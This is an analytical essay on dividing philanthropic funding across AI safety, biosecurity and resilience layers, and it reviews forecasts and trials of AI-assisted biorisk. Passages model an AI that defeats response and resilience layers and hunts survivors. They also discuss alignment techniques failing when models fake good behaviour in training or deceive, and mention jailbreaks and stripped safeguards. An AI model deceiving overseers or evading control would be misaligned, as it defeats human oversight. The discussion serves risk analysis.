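Others have usually spent money on a problem before a new funder arrives, so the new funder starts partway along the curve. In the earlier case where both risks have a scale of 500, if others have already spent $1 billion on the larger risk and nothing on the smaller, the larger risk has fallen to 1.08 points. Another million would remove only 0.002 points from the larger risk, compared with 0.004 from the smaller. A new donor with $100 million should therefore spend all of it on the smaller risk, and so should later donors, until spending on that risk reaches $307 million.

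The field can therefore be broad even if every donor in it is narrow. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes how donors give to the best charity until it has no room for more money, and the next donors move on to the next best. That works if donors can see what others have given. Suppose instead that ten donors with $100 million each decide at the same time. If both risks have a scale of 500 and neither has received any funding, each donor will choose the larger risk, and together they will put the whole $1 billion into it. The result is 0.14 points worse than if they had coordinated.

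*Diversity In Giving* considers several remedies. Each donor could diversify, or choose partly at random, but then charities spend more staff time processing the gifts. Donors could instead give to an intermediary such as GiveWell, which evaluates charities and can pass the money to the best one that still has room for it. A large foundation does something similar when it fills the gaps that smaller donors leave.

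Funders may also try to outguess one another. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. If two funders have the same favourite project, each would like the other to pay for it, so that it can spend its own money on another project it likes. If each funder takes the others' refusal as evidence against a project, a good project may get no funding.

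A donor to AI safety therefore needs up-to-date information about the funding of specific work. The OpenAI Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio reduces the value of the next dollar spent on pathogen detection. A donor can learn much less from the foundation's $25 billion pledge, because most of that money has no announced recipient.

### When a small share buys nothing

The calculations so far assume that the first dollar in a field is the most useful. Often it isn't; for example, paying half the cost of a laboratory doesn't produce half the results. Tomasik notes that seed money can be vastly more important than later donations because it determines whether a new organisation gets started.

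Suppose the smaller risk still has a scale of 100, but the first $50 million spent on it buys only buildings, equipment and a team, which are necessary but don't reduce the risk. If a donor with $100 million put $35 million into this field, as the table suggests, that money would now have no effect on the risk, and 9.03 points of risk would remain. Giving everything to the larger risk would leave 8.55 points, which is the best this donor can do.

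A $1 billion funder should still pay the $50 million entry cost for the smaller risk. Its best split is $773 million on the larger risk and $227 million on the smaller one, which leaves 2.05 points of risk, compared with 3.08 if it spends everything on the larger risk. The break-even budget is about $383 million. Just below that, the funder should spend nothing on the smaller risk, and just above it, about $124 million. Spending only $20 million on the smaller risk never makes sense unless other funders cover the rest of the entry cost. If they have already paid all of it, each dollar of the next $22 million spent there reduces risk more than the first dollar spent on the larger risk.

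Fixed costs of this sort are a reason against funding a small programme in every field connected with AI. They also give funders a reason to make joint commitments, in which each promises money on condition that the others do. *The one charity theorem* limits the argument to thresholds that donors can predict. Someone who gives $50 to a crowdfunding campaign rarely knows what others will contribute, so the gift slightly raises the chance of reaching the target, as every other $50 does. A foundation negotiating directly with a laboratory is more likely to know how much more money is needed.

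### Splitting to find something out

A grant can also be worth making for what the funder learns from it. Tomasik compares this to algorithms that deliberately try options that look inferior, in case they are better than they seem. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* adds that active donors may get information more easily from the charities they support.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and one field reliably produces 1 unit of good per million dollars. A newer field has a 25% chance of producing 3 units per million and a 75% chance of producing nothing, so it averages 0.75 units per million. A funder who must commit all the money at once should choose the reliable field and get 100 units.

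The funder could instead spend $10 million on the new field to find out for certain whether it works. If it does, the remaining $90 million goes there too, and the total is 300 units. If it doesn't, the remaining money goes to the reliable field and produces 90 units. The average is 142.5 units, compared with 100 from funding only the reliable field, even though the test money went to the option that looked worse. Any test costing less than about $67 million would be worth paying for.

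The benefit comes entirely from the funder's willingness to move the money afterwards. If it spends $10 million on the new field and puts the other $90 million into the reliable one whatever happens, it gets 97.5 units on average, less than if it had funded only the reliable field. The funder must also learn the result before it has spent the main budget. So a funder that says it supports many fields in order to learn should be able to show grants it later stopped or expanded because of what it found.

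### What a unit of risk reduction costs

To equalise marginal value, a funder needs to know what the next dollar achieves in each field. Writers on existential risk, which covers extinction and comparably permanent losses, often express this as the cost of reducing that risk by one basis point, a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody has measured this cost, and NunoSempere points out that a randomised trial is impossible because we can't start several copies of the world and try a different policy in each. There is also no public AI safety evaluator comparable to GiveWell, though a contributor to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* says that Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors.

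A forum user called Linch gave an influential estimate in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021). Linch was comfortable funding projects that reliably removed a basis point of risk for about $100 million, leaned towards paying $300 million when the opportunity was urgent, and leaned against paying $1 billion. Linch reached the $100 million figure by working backwards from one unnamed project that people had come to think worth funding, then adjusting for personal bias and possible future funding. A friend who divided the available money by the remaining risk, then allowed for diminishing returns, got similar or slightly smaller numbers. In 2022 Linch warned that the figures were not robust and that basing large decisions on them could set off a cascade of people copying one another.

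The charity evaluator SoGive used them anyway, with many warnings. Its *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* collected answers from Linch and other forum users and calculated median low, middle and high estimates of $100 million, $1 billion and $5.17 billion per basis point. SoGive tentatively adopted the middle figure as its standard. The answers clustered around $1 billion even though people had used different methods. SoGive still thought they were too shaky to guide the most important decisions.

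NunoSempere tried three calculations, first made some years before their 2026 publication:

- Dividing $3 billion to $15 billion of available money by a total risk of 7% to 30% gives about $5.4 million per basis point. A project that cheap deserves enthusiastic funding.
- Dividing the cost of the AI safety community so far by a guess at how much risk it has removed (between 0.01% and 2%) gives anything from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.
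- Imagining 10 million to 100 million people working for decades to eliminate a certain catastrophe gives about $3 billion. A project more expensive than that is probably a mistake.

The estimate for AI safety research also depends heavily on how the simulation results are averaged. The median cost is $26.7 million per basis point of risk reduction, but the mean is about $94 billion, because in some simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing and the cost per basis point becomes enormous. A donor should average the risk reduction per dollar instead, which gives 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The two averages differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

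*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* considers the number of people working on AI safety instead of the amount of money spent. It measures risk in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so a hundred of them make a basis point. The model assumes that an AI safety workforce of ideal size could remove a certain amount of risk, and applies diminishing returns as the workforce grows towards that size. The introduction calls the models "extremely naive and simple" and says they assume a risk from AI above 20%.

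Many larger figures describe what safety is worth rather than what it costs. NunoSempere makes the comparison that even if headphones would improve your life by $6,000, you shouldn't pay that much when an excellent pair costs less than $500. Open Philanthropy's figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, was the threshold at which preventing catastrophe would beat its work on global poverty, not an estimate of the lowest price available.

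*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* also concerns the value of reducing risk. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Removing one basis point (0.01%) of risk is worth $1,000 per person, or roughly $340 billion across the US population. The paper concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for all of humanity would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid even the low risk implied by the views of AI researcher Yann LeCun.

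These are strong arguments for a larger total budget, but they don't help a funder divide it. If two grants reduce the chance of the same catastrophe, a basis point of reduction is worth the same from either, and only the relative cost matters. The cost estimates are far too rough for that comparison. In the worked example, the smaller risk deserves the first dollar once its scale falls below 125, only a factor of four from the original 500. NunoSempere's cost range for AI safety research alone spans a factor of nearly 700.

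The published costs suggest that the worked example understates how large a funder must be before it should split its budget. The first million dollars in the example removes 1.6 basis points of risk, or one for every $625,000, which is far cheaper than almost all of the published figures. A starting price of $100 million per basis point for the 8-point risk would require raising the scale from $500 million to $80 billion. If the smaller risk had the same scale, a funder would have to spend about $111 billion on the larger one before splitting made sense, so Landsburg's advice to concentrate would apply to every existing AI safety funder.

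High prices could also mean that funders have used up the cheap opportunities, or that money cannot remove most of the remaining risk. Returns may then fall quickly even though the danger is still large. Funders can look for signs of this in their own grants, for example by checking whether the weakest applicants they funded this year are noticeably worse than last year's. This would help them decide whether to expand a programme or start another, though it wouldn't give them a cost per basis point of risk reduction.

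### Should donors avoid risk?

Some donors split because they hate the idea that their money might achieve nothing. A post on the blog The Ethical Economist uses an example from a paper by the philosophers Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Thomas to show how this motive can lead to a worse choice. A coin toss decides how well the world goes. If the donor does nothing, the result is worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Charity A raises these to 20 and 10, and Charity B raises them to 11 and 21. The world is better off with B, which offers an even chance of 11 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. But the donor's own contribution is a certain 10 with A, and either 1 or 21 with B, so someone who wants to be sure of having made a difference chooses A, the worse option for the world. A reader replied that a donor could rule out options as clearly inferior as A and still be cautious about the rest. That would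 avoid this result, but it doesn't explain why the donor's personal contribution should matter so much.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, makes a more careful case for dividing donations. Buchak's risk-avoidant donor gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. Suppose project A has a 50% chance of saving 100 people and project B, independently, has a 50% chance of saving 80, and that half the money saves half as many. Giving everything to A saves 50 people on average, and an even split saves 45. One way to express caution is to square the probability of reaching each better outcome. By that measure, giving everything to A scores 0.25 × 100 = 25. The split scores 27.5, because it has a 75% chance of saving somebody. The cautious donor therefore splits the money, even though this saves five fewer people on average.

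Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, objects that you may reasonably give up some expected income for your own peace of mind, but when a gamble affects other people you should maximise their expected welfare. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, reached the same conclusion for a single donation. This seems right in the example above, because the five lives belong to people who get no benefit from the donor's caution. Snowden accepts that there are other good reasons to split, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions.

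The dispute over risk-avoidance matters less than it appears to when the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe. Every donor who prefers to avoid catastrophe should then want the lowest total probability of it, however cautious they are. In the $1 billion example, cautious and risk-tolerant donors should both prefer a 2.94% chance of catastrophe to a 3.08% chance. Caution matters when catastrophes differ in severity. It then favours work against the worst of them, such as preventing extinction rather than a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, and could lead a donor to fund fewer domains.

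Buchak's other reason for dividing money, aversion to ambiguity, is harder to dismiss. It applies when a funder doesn't know the odds. A funder might know that one of two research approaches would remove 2 points of risk and the other none, but have no idea how likely each is to be the useful one. Splitting the money equally would guarantee a reduction of 1 point if returns are constant. A funder that can assign even rough probabilities has to decide whether it still wants that guarantee, because backing the likelier approach would remove more risk on average.

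Donors who only want to maximize the expected good they do can still have reason to avoid financial risk. Tomasik imagines a charity that prevents 1 unit of suffering per dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units per dollar after that. If a fall in the stock market cuts its budget from $110 million to $90 million, the next dollar donated prevents 1 unit instead of 0.9. In *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, Paul Christiano expects the money available to a charitable cause to rise and fall roughly in line with the market. AI safety funding is particularly exposed to market falls because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI. If AI shares collapsed, many grantees could lose support at once, and a donor who had sold such shares earlier could fund unusually valuable work with the proceeds. That is a good reason to diversify the investments that pay for grants, however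 many fields the grants go to.

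## Does defence in depth call for funding several layers?

The risks from separate dangers add up, but a single disaster has to get past every layer of defence to cause extinction. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it grows to a global scale, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. For instance, people in isolated places might survive on stored food and rebuild.

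Let c be the chance that a risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

With the invented values c = 0.2, g = 0.5 and e = 0.1, p is 1%. Halving any one of these values also halves p, to 0.5%. But cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 0.5 percentage points, cutting g by 0.1 lowers it by 0.2 points, and cutting e by 0.1 lowers it by the full 1 point, because resilience then never fails. An applicant's promise to make a layer ten percentage points more reliable therefore isn't enough for a funder to work out how much risk the grant would remove.

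Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times. A probability close to 1 may be very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, nobody can do much to keep the damage local, so g is close to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would therefore spend nothing on that layer and put the money into finding and deflecting asteroids and securing food for the years after an impact.

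They conclude that a funder with enough money should support all three layers if each has a decent chance of working. The multiplication alone doesn't establish this. Suppose halving c, the prevention factor, always cost $100 million, however many times it had already been halved, and halving g or e always cost more. The funder should then spend everything on prevention. Splitting the money makes sense only because of diminishing returns, which make later halvings in a layer more expensive than the first.

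For example, suppose the first halving costs $100 million in prevention, $150 million in response and $300 million in resilience, and each further halving within a layer costs twice as much as the one before. A funder with $100 million should spend it all on prevention. A funder with $1.05 billion can halve c twice, g twice and e once, which reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.03%. If it spent everything on prevention, it could halve c three times for $700 million, but the remaining $350 million would cover less than half of a fourth halving, so the risk would still be about 0.1%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that defence in depth tends to be the best policy "if and only if we can spend relatively much in total".

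Their model covers one risk, or one fixed basket of risks, at a time. It can help a funder choose between screening orders of synthetic DNA and stockpiling respirators, but not between biosecurity and alignment research. They point out that it could be extended by giving each risk its own c, g and e. The funder would then need to know how much funding would change each number, and nobody has good estimates of that. The model also leaves out interactions between layers, such as travel restrictions that contain a pandemic but slow research on a treatment.

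The model also covers only extinction. For a funder that wants to avoid any global catastrophe, the relevant figure is c × g, which is 10% in the example, and resilience doesn't reduce it. Permanent loss of control fits the model poorly too, because people might survive it but be unable to correct the AI systems in charge, and stored food wouldn't help with that. Spending on the last layer is therefore easiest to justify for a funder that cares far more about extinction than about other disasters.

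### When one failure defeats several layers

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several barriers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a power-cut response plan stored only on a computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a real case in which one system's recovery depended on another's. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff couldn't get to work by road or rail.

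A capable adversary can cause such failures on purpose. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an AI that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals as an "agency risk", meaning that a deliberate actor is trying to reach everyone. Unlike an asteroid, such an actor can anticipate people's survival plans and act against them.

Suppose that when a catastrophe gets past prevention, there is a 2% chance that an AI behind it can defeat both later layers, so that g = e = 1. The 2% is invented, because nobody knows whether an AI could really beat the world's biological and cyber defences. In the other 98% of cases the layers work as before. Total risk is now

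p = 0.2 × (0.98 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 1 × 1) = 1.38%

The formula p = c × g × e still holds if g and e are averages over both kinds of case. The average g rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. But the catastrophes that get past response include a disproportionate number of the unstoppable ones, so the average e rises from 0.10 to about 0.135. Someone who estimated e from ordinary disasters would put the total risk too low, at about 1%.

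Halving c still removes half of the total risk. Halving the ordinary g, through better detection for example, now removes only about 36% of it, because this doesn't help in cases where the AI would defeat the response anyway. Even if both later layers worked perfectly in every ordinary case, a 0.4% risk would remain. The table shows the same calculation for other probabilities of joint failure.

| Chance that an AI defeats both later layers | Total risk | Share removed by halving c | Share removed by halving ordinary g | Risk left if the later layers never fail otherwise |
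|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2% | 1.38% | 50% | 36% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 2.90% | 50% | 16% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 10.50% | 50% | 2% | 10.00% |

A more capable adversary strengthens the case for preventing the catastrophe. With the 2% chance included, the $1.05 billion funder should switch to halving c three times and g once, which costs $850 million and leaves a risk of 0.11%. The earlier plan costs $200 million more and leaves a risk of 0.13%. Response should still get some money, but resilience should no longer get any.

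This result depends on an assumption about c, namely that the prevention work stops the highly capable AI as often as it stops anything else. If a filter halves the ordinary catastrophes by keeping terrorists from getting a chatbot's help, but has no effect on an AI acting for itself, it removes 0.49 of the 1.38 points, or about 36%, the same as halving the ordinary g. The argument therefore favours preventing the catastrophes that later layers cannot stop, which mostly means alignment research and other work to keep AI systems under control. It does not favour a grant merely because the work comes early in the chain. And if an AI that can defeat response and resilience is also good at evading prevention, then c is above 0.2 for the systems that matter most.

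Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, look for common causes of failure among prevention techniques. They first calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail independently 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail together, the chance of failure is 10%, and a single technique that fails 1% of the time would be ten times safer than all of them combined.

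They then judge whether seven alignment techniques are vulnerable to each of seven conditions that could make them fail, such as AI systems learning to fake good behaviour early in training. Three techniques that developers can fairly easily add to current training share five of the seven weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, an AI rates them; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if, for example, judging an answer turned out to be about as hard as producing it. Two other techniques, debate and representation engineering, complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal activity that goes with a trait such as dishonesty. By their ratings, the only weakness that clearly affects both is that a model may behave well in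 training and dangerously elsewhere.

These ratings aren't reliable enough to determine how a funder divides its money. They are reasoned judgements rather than experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their table and text also disagree in places. In the table, they rate iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion between AI systems, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both.

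The sounder general lesson for funders is that a second technique can add more protection by failing in different cases from the first than by failing less often. Suppose the technique in use fails 10% of the time. A new one that fails 5% of the time, but only in cases where the old one also fails, reduces the combined failure rate to 5%. A much worse technique that fails 20% of the time, independently of the old one, reduces it to 2%. Dung and Mai therefore want research funders to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses, even when they are less reliable on their own. They add that some of the more independent approaches would make AI systems more expensive or less capable, which competing companies are unlikely to accept, and that publicly funded projects may be better placed to try them.

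### Adapting society as well as the AI

Most of the prevention discussed so far changes AI systems or controls who can use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that this would become harder as more people became able to build powerful models. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. Some developers release models without safeguards, and users can often remove safeguards from models they download. Safeguards also hinder good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to medical students.

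They therefore proposed more work on adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking its existence and spread as fixed. They compare adaptation to building flood defences, which complements cutting carbon emissions, and cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Their framework follows a harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Work on the AI itself comes before each of the first two stages, and adaptation comes before each of the other three.

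Bernardi and colleagues divide ways of reducing harm from AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. Avoidance is making it harder to find out who the staff are. Defence is training them to spot the emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. A remedy is planting false documents among the real ones, which reduces the value of what the criminal steals if he gets in. For gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, their examples are limits on automating high-stakes decisions, a requirement that humans oversee them, and government powers to remove a harmful AI from a position of authority. They offer these examples to show how the framework can prompt ideas, and don't claim that any of the measures would work.

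Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would class avoidance and most defence as prevention, and most remedies as response. The two groups also use "resilience" differently. Bernardi and colleagues use it to mean a society's capacity to identify risks from AI, choose adaptations, carry them out and check whether they helped. Someone who funds "resilience" could therefore be paying for a system of reporting AI accidents or, in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense, for emergency food.

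The case for adaptation and the common-cause calculation support different funding choices, but they apply to different AI systems. Adaptation matters most for capabilities that are already cheap and widespread, because nobody can keep every copy of a model from people who would misuse it. The common-cause calculation applies mainly to the most capable systems, which come from a few developers. Bernardi and colleagues themselves expect controls on the leading systems to remain more practical than controls on every system above a fixed level of capability. A funder can accept both arguments and fund later layers against misuse by ordinary criminals while relying mainly on prevention against a highly capable AI.

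Later researchers have tried to make adaptation measurable. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators into three groups: conditions that leave a country vulnerable, its ability to cope just after a shock, and its ability to adapt over the longer term. For cyberattacks, these could include dependence on digital services, how quickly organisations install security updates, and the supply of future specialists. A trial on Australia suggested that the country could improve its emergency stockpiles and its screening of purchases that might be used for chemical or biological weapons. But the team had no standard for how much resilience is enough, and did not attempt an overall score. Such indicators could help funders meet the fourth condition of the coherence test, which is to name in advance a finding that would lead them to move money, but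 only once someone has shown that better results on the indicators mean less harm.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the same framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tries it on Microsoft's public documents. It counts wide deployment as adding to society's vulnerability, and tools that let customers notice and stop a failing agent as adding to society's ability to cope. The paper also warns that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword that shifts responsibility onto the people who have to live with the technology, and that technology companies already use the word to promote their philanthropy and oppose regulation. The warning is relevant to the OpenAI Foundation because its resilience funding comes from a stake in a company whose products create some of the need for that funding.

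The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence of how well adaptation works against dangers that involve AI. Its examples of measures to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards all come from experience with other dangers. Against biological attack, they run from screening DNA orders to contact tracing, vaccine stockpiles and stronger international rules. The lack of evidence is less worrying for vaccines or offline backups, which don't depend on how an attack began, than for public education about AI or labels on AI-generated video.

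### Which grants strengthen which layer

Most of the largest grants announced in 2026 fund prevention. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, meaning ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if its goals are wrong. Together, the two grants probably give more protection than two grants for similar training methods would, because control is meant to work when alignment has failed. Dung and Mai did not rate this kind of monitoring, but they consider it promising as an extra layer because it differs so much from the techniques they rated.

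| Layer | Examples | What the money is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention, in the AI | Resolution; Redwood Research; the UK's Alignment Project | Make AI systems safe, or contain them if they are not |
| Prevention, outside the AI | Screening of DNA orders; governance of mirror life | Keep people and AI agents from obtaining biological weapons |
| Response | SecureBio's early warning; Blueprint Biosecurity's work on protective equipment and air disinfection | Notice an outbreak and slow its spread |
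| Resilience | Food production without farms; national food stocks | Keep survivors alive after a global catastrophe |
| No single layer | Epoch AI's data on AI progress; training of new specialists | Supply information and people to the other layers |

Some grants belong in different rows depending on the disaster. Coefficient Giving has supported ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for people who run critical infrastructure. Those respirators count as response in an ordinary pandemic, but would count as resilience if mirror bacteria had permanently contaminated the environment. Epoch AI's work belongs to the first step in the cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe, identifying which risks are coming. It blocks nothing by itself, so its value depends on somebody acting on what it finds.

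The later layers receive much less money. Biosecurity makes up about 13% of Coefficient Giving's combined AI and biosecurity figures for 2026. Even if all of it went to response and resilience, which it doesn't, prevention would still receive far more. Funding from the UK AI Security Institute is similarly uneven. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its seed grants for protecting societal systems total at most £4 million. Its Alignment Project has more than £27 million.

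A funder worried mainly about a highly capable AI would want such an imbalance. Coefficient Giving and the institute may have reached it for other reasons, and neither has published estimates of the cost of halving each layer's failure rate. Hospitals, health ministries and power companies also already pay for much of society's response.

Resilience, in the narrow sense of helping survivors recover, gets the least funding. Coefficient Giving lists food production without agriculture and larger food stockpiles among the work it is much less likely to fund. In the model, this is a mistake only if e is cheap to halve and survivors could outlast the catastrophe. Stored food might save the species after an engineered plague or a nuclear winter, but if an AI were hunting survivors, e would be close to 1 and hard to change, like the asteroid's g.

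## Do biosecurity and cybersecurity grants reduce misuse of AI?

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a model that will help and a way to turn that help into harm. Safeguards on the model target the first, while biosecurity and cybersecurity grants mostly target the second, through defences such as screening DNA orders, cleaning indoor air and updating hospital servers. These defences can work even when a model's safeguards fail. In a computer-only study published by Scale AI, nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barrier to getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses, even though the models had safeguards.

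### From a biosecurity grant to fewer attacks

A biological attacker has to obtain materials, make something dangerous with them, release it, and rely on it to spread faster than people can respond. Funders pay for barriers at each of these points.

Some barriers control who can get dangerous materials and tools. Governments license laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens, and developers can limit specialised biological AI tools to researchers whose identities they have verified. Grants for this work tend to pay for drafting the rules and building the checks, and they achieve little if an attacker can get the same pathogen or tool from a less careful supplier.

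Screening DNA orders has the same weakness. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering and whether the sequence looks dangerous, which makes an attempt harder and gives somebody a chance to report it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than 50 specialists, several of whom called screening a particularly useful measure outside the AI model. But screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers take part. A 2024 US framework tried to increase participation by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 the White House ordered a replacement within 90 days, but it had not appeared by February 2026. A grant can therefore produce better screening software and still protect few people if too many suppliers don't screen.

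Early detection can start the response to a release sooner, though it can't prevent the release. But naturally occurring microbes repeatedly set off false alarms in BioWatch, the US government programme that samples city air for biological agents, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that these alarms undermined trust in the system. A programme that tests 1,000 samples a week and wrongly flags one in a thousand would raise 52 false alarms a year. If a real attack happened in three years out of every thousand, only about one alarm in 17,000 would be genuine. Faster sequencing is therefore much more useful when the funder also pays for a quick way to confirm an alarm, and when officials have agreed beforehand how to respond to a confirmed one.

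Protective equipment and clean air come into use after a release and depend on all the assumptions behind the Columbia grant. Medicines are the last barrier. Snyder-Beattie warns that attackers can design around them, and the same may be true of detection. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that attackers can now use computers to design threats that evade surveillance built for natural pathogens. That strengthens the case for untargeted sequencing, like SecureBio's, and for the ability to develop a new vaccine quickly. AI may help develop the vaccine, as the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Shifts the Offense-Defense Balance in Biosecurity* discusses, but some of the same tools make misuse easier.

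*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* describes a 2025 report in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that attackers already have an advantage over defenders in biology.

### How much danger does AI add?

As with clean air, only part of these barriers' benefit can justify paying for them from an AI budget, and the size of that part depends on how much AI raises the risk.

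*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how their estimates would change under various assumptions about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

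| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In one scenario in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, AI raises the forecast risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and safeguards lower it to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added. The abstract gives the 0.4% soon after a figure of 1.5%, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point. The 0.4% assumes several safeguards together, so a funder of DNA screening can't claim the whole reduction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains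 that respondents had to imagine companies keeping their leading models closed and guarding them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules), while major economies required DNA companies to screen both customers and orders.

The 0.3% is what respondents expected with no condition attached, so it includes whatever AI progress they thought likely by 2028 and isn't quite a forecast for a world without AI advances. Above all, these figures are judgements, and deliberate or accidental epidemics on this scale are so rare that nobody can check an annual risk of 0.3% against a track record.

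One of the survey's conditions has since come true, which allows a partial check. Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the best virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied an annual risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that when the institute later questioned a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%. Their question was even slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is loose because the panels differed, but it suggests that forecasters saw passing the virology test as weaker evidence of real danger than the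 first panel had expected. The second panel also disagreed widely, and the middle half of its answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, which is a different skill from knowing why an experiment failed. The study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked without instruction on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly assigned half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

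Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and generally got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

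The trial is the best public evidence on novices, but it cannot rule out a worrying effect. So few participants completed the tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The trial also let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. It used models from mid-2025; newer ones may explain procedures better, and people may have learned to ask better questions. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, whereas a real attacker would have to set up the laboratory.

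AI has helped people much more in studies of written work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. An attacker needs more than a plan, and Hong and colleagues' results suggest that a plan isn't the hardest part for novices to get.

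Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their panel to predict them. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, whose opinion a funder might trust most, predicted 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters came closest with 8% and 16%. So specialists have underestimated how quickly AI would master the written test and overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory.

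After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 panellists who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the panellists' own account, it would rise to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. A funder could announce in advance that such a result would lead it to move money between fields, which would make a repeat good value even though a trial protects nobody directly.

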